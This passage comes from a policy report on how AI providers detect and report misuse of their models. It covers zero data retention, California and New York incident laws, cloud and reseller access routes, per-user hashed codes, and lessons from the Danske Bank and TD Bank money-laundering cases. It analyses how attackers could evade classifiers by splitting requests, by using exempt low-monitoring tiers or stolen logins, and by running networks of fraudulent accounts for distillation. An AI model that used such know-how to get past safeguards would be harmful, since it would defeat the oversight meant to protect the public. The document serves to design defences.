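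AI providers' clearest reporting duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a large provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* also makes developers who build products on its models responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law.

The duty to report does not include a duty to search, a distinction that matters under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government but not by private companies. De Mello Barreto cites *United States v. Rosenow*, in which a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Internet companies were free not to search their users' data, so a company that chose to search was not acting for the government. If Congress ordered AI providers to search conversations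 for weapons requests, a defendant could argue that the provider was acting for the government and needed a warrant.

Newer state laws on AI incidents cover little customer misuse. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition covers injuries resulting from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over a model, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Customer misuse would normally fall under this last category. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through expert-level help with a biological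 weapon.

The alert at the gene-therapy firm would not qualify as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed. SB 53 also has a faster, 24-hour reporting duty, but it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Since lawmakers amended it in 2026, it has used largely the same definition as California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered unauthorised use of a frontier model, if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Using a stolen login to ask about pathogens might have met that test. Under the current definitions, neither state clearly requires a provider to report an attempted weapons project that it stopped, even though a failed attempt may be the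 best warning available.

### Warning other companies

If one provider bans a suspect, the suspect can open an account with another. Banks face the same problem, and two sections of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 deal with it.

Section 314(a) lets FinCEN send banks the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering. Each bank usually has two weeks to search its accounts from the past 12 months and its transactions from the past six months, and it reports any match. Section 314(b) is the legal basis for the sharing between banks mentioned earlier. Before sharing, a bank must register with FinCEN and check that the other bank has registered. It may not reveal whether it has filed a SAR.

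An AI version of section 314(a) would work fairly well under ZDR. A provider could search its vetting files, payment details and flag counts for a named suspect without reading any conversations. It could not tell investigators whether anyone has sought help with a particular organism, which may be what they most want to know. A provider with access to customer-held records could search them for that, but it would be searching many companies' private conversations on the government's behalf, which raises constitutional problems.

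Information sharing between AI companies relies on contracts. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement lacks the protection from lawsuits that section 314(b) gives banks, so a company that wrongly named a customer to its competitors would have to defend itself under ordinary law.

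ZDR also limits what a company can usefully share. A company can easily describe a new jailbreak if it has the text, but with ZDR traffic it may know only that an account produced unusual scores. The scores are of little use to another company, because its classifiers use different scales. Network addresses, stolen keys and payment details are more useful. The companies could hash these with a shared secret key and compare the results, so that each learned only about suspects who had also used its own service.

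### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations involving gun violence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later in February that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not meet its test for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it contacted the police only after the shooting.

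This was a consumer account, and OpenAI had the conversations. Its automated systems flagged them, and its staff read them and banned the user. The failure was in the threshold for telling anyone outside the company, and keeping more text would not have fixed that.

OpenAI then changed its rules, and at the end of February it told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the new rules. It had also discovered that the shooter kept using ChatGPT after the ban by opening a second account.

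The published wording of OpenAI's test for telling the police has changed relatively little. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the earlier test as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026 OpenAI still required an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The important change is that a user no longer has to mention the target, the means and the timing. OpenAI also says mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases, and that it uses structured criteria to rate the overall risk.

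It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away but later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or it might only have added to the warnings they already had. Still, unlike OpenAI, the police could have combined the report with what they knew about the household.

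Requiring that a threat be "imminent" would cause more trouble in a case of catastrophic misuse. A shooter who already has a gun can act within hours, but someone making a biological weapon may need months. The danger may not look imminent until the weapon is nearly finished, and by then the person may no longer need the model. For the most severe harms, a provider should require only that the threat be credible.

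Under OpenAI's ZDR, the dozen employees would have had only ratings and counts to discuss. This makes it much harder for a provider to conclude that a threat is credible, so a referral rule written for cases where staff can read the conversations would produce almost no referrals of ZDR customers. The provider could count other evidence towards credibility, such as a false answer about a biosafety approval.

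### The case against wider reporting

With a lower threshold, providers would also report many innocent people to the police. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, probably mostly for reasons unrelated to violence. If a provider referred 1 percent of that many accounts, the police would receive 14,500 reports in six months, or about 79 a day. Some would concern novelists or people with morbid curiosity, and a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous.

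People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in a model just when a calm answer could help. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for users who are suicidal. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs these users to professional help, and OpenAI does not contact the police about them. TechNadu quotes OpenAI's reason, the "uniquely private nature" of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Angry people also say things in private that they will never act on.

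De Mello Barreto suggests several limits for any compulsory scheme. Automated systems would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and providers could send the government only flagged conversations. Police could not use the data to pursue lesser crimes they happened to find, and people could sue over improper access. These limits would answer much of the objection, since the systems would look for misuse such as attempts to build a pathogen, and the novelist's murder plot would fall outside that search.

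ZDR weakens the objection because a report that contains only account data and ratings exposes far less than a transcript does. But it also makes a classifier's wrong rating harder for a scientist to disprove if neither the provider nor the employer kept the conversation. A provider that reports such a case should tell the police how often similar alerts have proved false, and include any explanation the customer gave.

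A duty to report could also make providers less willing to look for misuse. De Mello Barreto warns that companies which must report only what they find may choose to find less, and ZDR would give them an easy and respectable way to do so. Lawmakers could address this by also requiring a minimum level of monitoring, but they would then be mandating the search. The court in *Rosenow* was careful to say that the child-abuse law had not done that.

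## Traffic that comes through clouds, resellers and customers' products

The provider in the gene-therapy case could call the firm about one employee. Often a provider has nobody to call, because the user reached the model through another company. For example, a student might ask a homework app how to make a toxic compound. The app's maker may buy access to Claude from a reseller, which may itself get Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic, the model's developer, would have no contract with the student or the app's maker, and might never see the question.

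When several companies are in the chain, each can assume that another is watching for misuse. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, tried to prevent this with a framework it released in May 2026. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) explains that every activity must have exactly one accountable party, and that "shared" is not an acceptable answer. The rule is sensible, but making a company accountable does not give it the information it needs. For example, the reseller may know the user's name but have no classifier for dangerous biology, while Anthropic has such a classifier but doesn't know who the user is.

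### Three routes to a model

A cloud platform sells models from many developers through its own accounts. A software firm builds a model into a product, such as the homework app. A reseller sells plain access to many clients under its own account. The table shows who had which duties in late 2026. Some entries on suspension are inferred from who operates each service.

| Route | Who contracts with the customer or user | Who can see stored content | Who runs the main detector | Who can suspend whom |
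|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon: the cloud customer |
| Claude Fable or GPT Astra on Google Cloud | Google, with the developer's terms on top | Google | Google and the developer | Google: the cloud customer |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft: the cloud customer |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft for billing, Anthropic for the service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Either: the cloud customer |
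| Software firm using the API directly | The firm | The firm, and the developer if it retains data | The developer | The firm: one user. The developer: one user's code or the whole firm |
| Reseller with a pooled account | The reseller | The reseller, and the developer if it retains data | The developer | The reseller: one client. The developer: usually the whole reseller |

One advantage of splitting the work this way is that Amazon could notice an attacker who moves from Claude to an OpenAI model within one Bedrock account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see that move alone. But if the attacker also has an account directly with Anthropic, Amazon and Anthropic can link the two accounts only by exchanging account data.

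### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is the model marketplace of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's older position, stated in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, was that it neither stored prompts and responses nor shared them with model developers.

That changed in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To use either model, customers had to choose a setting that allowed AWS to retain their data and share it with the developer. The models were available for three days. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS announced on June 12 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access because of the US export-control directive. By October, AWS had replaced the sharing requirement with review by its own staff. The June setting still exists, but AWS's *Data retention* describes it as a legacy option that no longer sends anything to a developer.

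The current rules, set out there and in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, depend on the model.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection | Who may examine it | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Software, and AWS staff if a classifier flags the traffic | ZDR until December 31, 2026 for customers eligible for Anthropic's EFS |
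| Most OpenAI models | Only traffic that a classifier flags, up to 30 days | Software | Full ZDR for eligible customers who ask |
| Four OpenAI models, including gpt-oss-120b | Nothing under these rules | Nobody | None needed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | None needed |

The first two rows share a 30-day limit but differ in what AWS keeps. If an attacker splits a project into steps that each escape the classifier, AWS will have a record of every step for Fable and none for an OpenAI model. AWS also won't have the Fable record for customers with an exception until January, when it will start keeping up to 30 days of their traffic for automated checks. EFS is meant to let those customers hold the storage and the keys.

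If a company sets Bedrock to zero retention, Bedrock rejects its requests to Fable. Administrators can also lock the setting across the company. This design is good for both sides because customers never lose zero retention without choosing to, and no one gets the stronger model without the monitoring unless AWS has approved an exception.

When AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the customer's account to ask about the activity. It may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or does not reply. If the customer is a software firm with 50,000 users, all of them could lose access because nobody at the firm read the email.

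### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google Cloud puts the most capable models from other developers on a list called "Advanced AI". The list includes every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts to these models and their responses for up to 30 days, and customers cannot encrypt the logs with their own keys. Google and the developers run automated tools on the data. Google's staff may read flagged prompts, and may also question or suspend the customer. A model's developer can approve zero data retention (ZDR) for particular projects.

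Google's documentation also tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to turn on data sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google's instruction mentions only version 5, so it may be left over from June, when AWS had the same requirement. A customer with confidential material should ask which statement is correct.

Microsoft Foundry contains two quite different systems. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts. The monitoring of these models has four steps, which Microsoft describes in its guide to abuse monitoring:

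1. Classifiers give each prompt and response a category of harm and a severity.
2. Software scores the customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe flags raise the score, and so do signs of intent, such as repeated attempts at a jailbreak.
3. A language model reviews a sample of the flagged material. If it is not confident enough, a Microsoft employee may look.
4. Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension without that chance.

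Customers with sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes the storage and the human review. An AI model may still check prompts and responses as they pass through. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. If Microsoft finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, it may ask the customer to turn human review back on. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. Microsoft says some advanced models may have stricter criteria, but does not name those models.

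Microsoft provides the account and billing for Claude, and Anthropic runs the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two places where the models can run. If a customer runs Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Anthropic keeps flagged content there for its own review and sends classifier scores, identifiers and billing data to its own systems. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A company could therefore have two models in one Foundry account, with Microsoft reviewing flagged prompts for one and Anthropic reviewing them for the other.

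The clouds also differ in who operates EFS. Pogorelec reports that Google runs the safeguards on its own platform, Amazon runs them on Bedrock, and support for Foundry is still to come. Anthropic promised customers equivalent controls on all three clouds, but that does not guarantee equal detection. If Anthropic learns of a new attack from its direct traffic, Amazon and Google can look for it only after they receive and install the updated detector.

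### Hashed codes for end users

A software firm can help the AI developer tell the firm's users apart by attaching a hashed code, such as OpenAI's safety identifier, to each user's requests.

Counting flags by user helped at the biotechnology firm with 12 employees, and it helps even more in an app with many users. Suppose an app has 1,000 users who each send 200 requests, and the flag rates are again 2 percent for innocent users and 10 percent for malicious ones. The app would produce about 4,000 flags if every user were innocent, and only about 16 more if one were malicious. If each user has a code and the provider sets an alert at 12 flags per user, it has a 98 percent chance of catching the malicious user and can expect about one false alert among the other 999.

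Codes that identify individual users also make a milder penalty possible. OpenAI says that if a firm repeatedly crosses high risk thresholds with GPT-5, it returns an error and sends the firm a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole firm's access to the model. When the firm supplies user codes, OpenAI can instead delay one user's response while it runs more checks, or block that user. It currently applies such restrictions to suspicious biology and chemistry requests.

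Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires the codes. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves the choice to the firm. It also advises firms to store an ID with each request so they can find a violation in their own systems, which would matter a lot under ZDR.

The codes have several weaknesses:

- A user who opens five accounts in the app gets five codes. OpenAI relies on the firm to stop blocked users from coming back this way.
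- If people can use an app without logging in, the firm can send OpenAI a session code instead, but a new session normally means a new code.
- Codes do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so the firm has to send the same one each time. Software in between can also alter it. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes requests to many developers' models and, on one interface, cuts codes to 64 characters. OpenAI accepts 128. A firm that sends 128-character codes both directly and through the gateway would make each user look like two people.
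- A false alarm is hard to undo. OpenAI says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The firm could give an innocent user a new code, but it would have to be sure that the user was innocent.

Hashing also involves a trade-off between privacy and linking a person's accounts across apps. If every firm hashed email addresses with the same public method, OpenAI could recognise one person in ten different apps. But anyone with a list of a billion addresses could hash them all within minutes on an ordinary computer and see which codes matched. A secret key for each firm prevents that, but gives the same person a different code in every app. The secret key is the better choice for most products, because the developer can still count flags within each one.

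### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The developer can also compare accounts without help from the firms in between. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from Claude. This method, called distillation, trains one model on another model's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them.

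That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which would not make any one account stand out. Anthropic found the connections between accounts by comparing them. In DeepSeek's case, groups of accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and coordinated the timing of their traffic. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies partly through network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies in the industry confirmed its findings.

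A provider still has payment methods, timing and network addresses under ZDR, so it could have made many of these links without storing a conversation. But Anthropic also had the content of prompts, and its report does not show how many of the links it could have made from account data alone. Copying a model is also easier to spot than a few questions about a pathogen. If someone asks those questions through an app whose maker pays the bill, the payment and network data would describe the app's maker, not the user.

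### Correspondent banking and Danske Bank

Banks similarly handle payments for strangers. Suppose a company with an account in Tallinn wants to pay a supplier in dollars. Its Estonian bank keeps a dollar account at a correspondent bank in New York, which takes the money from that account and sends it to the supplier's bank. For payments of $3,000 or more, US rules generally require banks to pass along the sender's name with the money. The New York bank sees a name and an amount, but it has never met the sender and relies on the Estonian bank to have done so.

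Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, is a severe example of this problem. It acquired a bank in Estonia in 2007 and planned to move the business to the group's computer systems, but dropped the plan in 2008 because of the cost. The Estonian branch kept its own systems, so the group's customer records and transaction monitoring in Copenhagen did not cover it. Many of the branch's documents were also in Estonian or Russian.

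The branch did a lot of business with customers outside Estonia, many of them companies with ties to Russia and other former Soviet states. A law firm that Danske hired reported in 2018 that about 15,000 such customers had moved roughly €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015. By then it had examined about 6,200 of them and considered the great majority suspicious. Nobody has established how much of the €200 billion was criminal.

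About $160 billion passed through banks in the United States, according to the Justice Department. Danske pleaded guilty there in December 2022, admitting that it had misled the American banks about the branch's customers and controls, and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. One correspondent bank ended its relationship with the branch in 2013, but others kept clearing its dollars until 2015, so a single bank's suspicion did not stop the payments.

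The case shows that an AI developer should not rely on a reseller's description of its own checks, and that a company should not let a subsidiary or newly acquired product send traffic that the company's normal monitoring does not cover. The comparison understates what an AI developer can do, since one that runs the model can still screen every request, though without knowing the user's identity or history.

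### Identify the users or accept stricter limits

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets international standards for correspondent banking, said explicitly in 2016 that these standards do not require a correspondent bank to investigate all its partner's customers. If those customers can use the correspondent account directly, however, the partner must have checked them and be able to supply the information on request.

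A reseller's users are in roughly that position, because they send their own prompts straight to the model. A fair rule would give the reseller a choice:

| | Reseller identifies its users | Reseller pools its users |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives | A record for each client and a stable code for each person | One account |
| What the reseller keeps | The names and documents behind the codes, for inspection on request | Its ordinary records |
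| ZDR on the most capable models | Possible for each vetted client | No |
| Biology and cyber filters | Looser ones possible for verified people | Full filters |
| Response to a serious alert | Suspend one person or one client | Suspend the reseller if it cannot find the user |

Anthropic already has the technical parts of such a scheme. Its *User Profiles* describes how a platform can register each end user, or each company to which it resells Claude, and attach that record to requests. The record can show whether the user has special cyber access. The Korean edition, *사용자 프로필*, also describes separate encryption keys and storage for each client on Google Cloud. But the platform supplies the details, all of them optional, and Anthropic does not verify them. A developer that relied on these records alone would be trusting the reseller much as the American banks trusted Danske. It should at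 least ask for the documents supporting a random sample of the records.

Under the rule, a stable code costs almost nothing, but proof of identity can be expensive for a small company. If the homework app has 20,000 users and a document check costs $1.50, the bill is $30,000, which could bankrupt a three-person company. Some users would also leave rather than upload a passport, and an app for victims of domestic abuse may have good reason not to know their names. Banking also gives grounds for concern. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, and some small countries struggled to keep their links to foreign banks.

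Most small firms should therefore need only the codes. The homework app doesn't need looser biology filters and can probably manage without ZDR on the most capable model, so the limits in the right-hand column would affect it little. It could also restrict users to a limited set of prompts, as Anthropic suggests, which reduces the danger without identifying anyone.

The rule is hardest on a small company that makes software for laboratories. Its users need the answers that the filters block, and it cannot afford to vet hundreds of scientists. The AI developer can do the vetting instead. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets a platform's users apply to Anthropic directly through an enrolment link, so the platform does not have to judge their applications. This works only on platforms that support the programme, and only for cybersecurity. A similar link for biology would let scientists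 prove their identity once, to a developer that can afford to check it.

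## Keeping protection equal across customer tiers

A homework app gets full filters and full logging because its maker has little bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate its terms, and it often asks for less logging. If larger customers are monitored less, attackers have good reason to try to get into their accounts. Anthropic tried to prevent this for its most capable models in June 2026, but partly reversed the change twelve weeks later, after customers objected and a competitor offered an alternative.

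### The 30-day rule

On April 2, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The resulting rule took effect on June 9, when the company designated Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models. Anyone using either model, on any platform, had to accept at least 30 days of retention. The June edition of Anthropic's *Covered Models* offered no exception, so customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep that arrangement only on earlier models.

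The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It affected only organisations with ZDR, which were also the customers Anthropic most needed to cover if its stated reasons were right. It wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests, and it had seen thieves use stolen enterprise logins.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic says a log they cannot alter records every access. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Eligible customers could also add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs.

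These measures protect well against a curious employee but less well against a court order, and they don't help a law firm that has promised its clients that no outside company will store their documents.

### Customers object and OpenAI makes an offer

Many companies disliked the rule intensely. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who said clients had an "almost allergic reaction". In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies that relying on the leading AI developers could cost them their proprietary knowledge. Microsoft and Palantir sell software to those same companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data without permission. But customers can't easily check that promise, and ZDR makes them less dependent on it, because a provider cannot later train on text it has deleted.

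Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. She gave the General Data Protection Regulation as one reason. That probably overstates the law, which requires a company to justify how long it keeps personal data but does not forbid keeping it for 30 days. Anthropic's customers raised the more practical objection that a company adding a supplier to store sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts with them.

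Another worry was that the government might gain access to customers' conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the 30-day window lined up with a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. The order concerned models rather than conversations, so the overlap is weak evidence that the government planned to seek access to them. Still, keeping logs makes it possible for a government to demand them.

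In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to Axios. It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI instead promised on August 19 to keep offering ZDR on its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), its system for finding patterns without showing the text to its staff. The timing helped OpenAI win over customers unhappy with Anthropic, but it was still testing PSP with early customers. Its existing checks for ZDR customers judged each interaction individually, so a company that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI that week would have gained privacy but lost the kind of monitoring both developers considered necessary.

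Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what such checks can miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an honest security engineer.

### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. EFS was not ready either, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR until it was. Anthropic had introduced retention as a safety measure, but by then it was also part of the commercial offer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company also announced a 75 percent cut in the price of reusing information the model had already processed. Constellation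 Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described ZDR and price together as the big win for customers.

Anthropic kept 30-day retention as the default and exempted some customers, although some headlines said it had dropped the requirement. The difference matters for safety because the exemption created a tier with weaker protection for the same model, whereas dropping the requirement for everyone would have kept protection equal.

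Pogorelec reports that, for the exempt customers, the safeguards screened only individual requests. Anthropic could still have used its "User Safety" classifier results to count an account's flags, but it has not described a system that did so.

EFS entered public beta in November, so exempt customers had Anthropic's most capable general model for roughly two to three months without the monitoring that the company had called essential in August. The 30-day rule had applied to them for only twelve weeks before that, and export controls had interrupted access to the models for part of those twelve weeks.

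The exemption also coincided with looser filters. Anthropic let customers use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, the first step in Houze's example, though not to write exploits for them. There was good reason for the change, since defenders need to find flaws to fix them, and the new filters also blocked 60 percent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. But by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been more cautious about allowing vulnerability searches for customers whose later requests it could not connect to the first.

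### The rule for Fable 5.2

Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models on November 9. The current edition of its *Covered Models* keeps the 30-day default but lets eligible organisations use EFS instead, or temporarily use Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 with ordinary ZDR for internal applications. The temporary offer does not mention Mythos, although the cyber programme recognises some existing exemptions for that model.

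The exempt tier could still grow, because some products built on Claude may extend ZDR to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic, and Anthropic wants to support more such products. Anthropic describes the arrangement as a transition but gives no general end date. Amazon has set an end date of December 31 for Bedrock. On Microsoft Foundry, exempt customers cannot move to EFS until Anthropic supports it there.

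Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. It may also withdraw an exemption in response to misuse, but it is less likely to detect misuse without cross-request monitoring.

### Coverage by setting

The table compares four settings as they stood in late 2026. The consumer row uses Anthropic's retention periods, and the ordinary API row describes OpenAI's API and Anthropic's Covered Models.

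| Setting | Who can get it | Text available for later checks | Screening of each request | Checks across requests | Who reviews an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | Anyone | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Yes | Possible on the text | Provider |
| Ordinary API | Most businesses | About 30 days | Yes | Possible on the text | Provider |
| Ordinary ZDR | Customers the provider approves | Flagged text at Anthropic, none at OpenAI | Yes | Scores and counts at most | Provider, often without the text |
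| Customer-held records | Eligible customers | Recent traffic in the customer's storage | Yes | On the text, by software | Customer, with a limited signal to OpenAI |

Per-request screening has the same coverage in every row. Checks across requests differ, and what a customer pays does not fully explain the difference. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and a subscriber to Claude Max, its expensive consumer plan, gets the same retention terms as a free user. The difference depends on the type of contract and whether the provider approves the customer. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the application form does not guarantee access.

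In practice, large customers have an advantage at each step because they have an account manager to ask, lawyers to negotiate and a security team to review the alerts. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic needed their help to build something they could use, but they also had an interest in limiting how closely it could monitor them.

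Consumers also contribute more training data to the detectors. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) tells users that sharing their conversations will make the company's systems for finding harmful content more accurate. Under EFS, Anthropic does not train its classifiers on the customer's stored conversations. A detector trained mostly on consumer chats may work less well on a bank's documents and code, even if the provider applies it equally to both.

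### Why an average hides the weakest tier

Suppose a provider fully monitors 90 percent of its traffic and catches 98 percent of the misuse there. The other 10 percent has weaker monitoring, which catches 30 percent. If misuse is spread evenly across the traffic, overall recall is

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 30% = 91.2%

The provider could truthfully say it catches 91 percent of misuse, but an attacker who can choose the weaker tier has only a 30 percent chance of being caught. If half of all attackers use that tier, overall recall falls to 64 percent, even though the provider has changed nothing.

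Getting into the weaker tier may be difficult. Let s be the chance that an attacker succeeds, for instance by stealing a login, and suppose the attacker gives up after one failure. The chance of getting in and escaping detection is s × 70 percent, compared with 2 percent in the fully monitored tier. The weaker tier is therefore the better choice if

s > 0.02 / 0.70 ≈ 2.9%

Vetting and login security would have to keep out about 97 of every 100 such attackers to make the two tiers equally safe.

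The result depends heavily on how good the stronger monitoring is, because better monitoring of ordinary customers makes exempt accounts more attractive to attackers. In the Magnet study, recall was 75 percent with linked sessions and 44.6 percent without. At those rates, the weaker tier is the better choice for an attacker only if the chance of getting into it is above 45 percent.

By the same arithmetic, money is better spent on the weaker tier. Raising recall in the main tier from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.9 percentage points to the average but doesn't help catch attackers in the weaker tier. Raising recall in the weaker tier from 30 to 50 percent adds 2 points to the average and cuts those attackers' chance of escaping detection from 70 to 50 percent.

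### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, the American retail bank of Canada's Toronto-Dominion group, shows what can happen when a company lets commercial pressure determine how much activity it monitors. The bank and its US parent company pleaded guilty to anti-money-laundering crimes in October 2024. According to the plea documents, senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets, including the compliance department's, were not supposed to grow from year to year, even though the bank's profits and risks were growing.

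The bank deliberately left whole types of transactions out of its automated monitoring. These included most cheques and all domestic automated clearing house payments, the electronic transfers Americans use for wages and household bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system did not monitor 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. Employees joked about how convenient the bank was for criminals, a reference to its slogan, "America's Most Convenient Bank".

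TD agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and its regulators. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, nearly all the civil penalties it imposed in fiscal 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also capped the assets of TD's two US banks at $434 billion. The cap may have hurt more than the fines because it stopped the banks from growing.

TD chose what to exclude from monitoring by payment type, much as HSBC had done by country, and Anthropic's exemption depends on the customer's contract. In each case, how much an activity is monitored depends on its category, regardless of how suspicious it is. Managers also had a commercial reason to leave the gap open, since it kept costs down at TD and helped Anthropic keep customers.

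The comparison fails in other respects. TD broke laws that required it to monitor, whereas no comparable US law requires an AI provider to link a customer's requests. Anthropic announced its exemption publicly and started building a replacement, while TD's managers knew about their gap for years and did not fix it. TD's software did not check the excluded payments, but Anthropic's classifiers still screen every exempt request. ZDR also serves the real interest that clients and patients have in confidentiality, whereas TD's spending limit gave nobody any privacy worth protecting.

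Wider coverage might not have stopped TD's worst case either. The largest network moved more than $470 million, much of it as cash that its members deposited at branches. Its leader gave TD employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Branch staff saw the money arrive, so the failure was partly that they didn't act on it. An AI provider could have the same problem under EFS if a customer's reviewers ignored their alerts.

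Prosecutors could at least add up TD's unmonitored payments afterwards, as they had HSBC's, whereas most of an exempt account's conversations are gone.

### The case for trusting large customers

A provider usually knows much more about a large bank than about a consumer it knows only by an email address and a credit card. Regulators supervise the bank, and its security team monitors employees' computers. If an employee uses Claude to attack a power company, the bank's own software might detect the connections to the power company's network even if Anthropic does not. Monitoring by the AI provider therefore adds less for the bank than for an unknown individual.

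That is a reasonable argument for lighter paperwork, but it doesn't fully answer the problem of insiders. The flag-counting example assumed that 10 of a million accounts were malicious, or one in 100,000. At that rate, a company with 200,000 employees would have two malicious ones. Background checks may reduce the number, but the provider learns little about individual employees by vetting the company. Employees may also have better access than consumers, since only organisations can apply for the higher tiers of Anthropic's cyber programme. A thief's requests are also harder to notice in a busy account.

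Companies' own monitoring has limits too. Security teams usually look for stolen data and infected computers, not for people using AI to get help with a pathogen. According to Anthropic, companies have long monitored their staff for insider risk and now want help monitoring AI agents, so their existing systems probably don't cover agents well enough to replace the provider's monitoring.

### Would strict rules drive customers to open models?

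Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see or monitor the requests. Forlini reports that companies are increasingly interested in "sovereign AI", which includes running such models on hardware or cloud systems they control. This takes more technical skill, and the models may be less capable in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the security firm Optiv, described the choice as trading control for responsibility.

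If strict retention rules push customers that way, the provider's detection rate could fall. Suppose that full monitoring would raise recall in the exempt tier from 30 to 98 percent but drive a share x of its traffic to open models, where the provider detects nothing. Full monitoring still catches more misuse if

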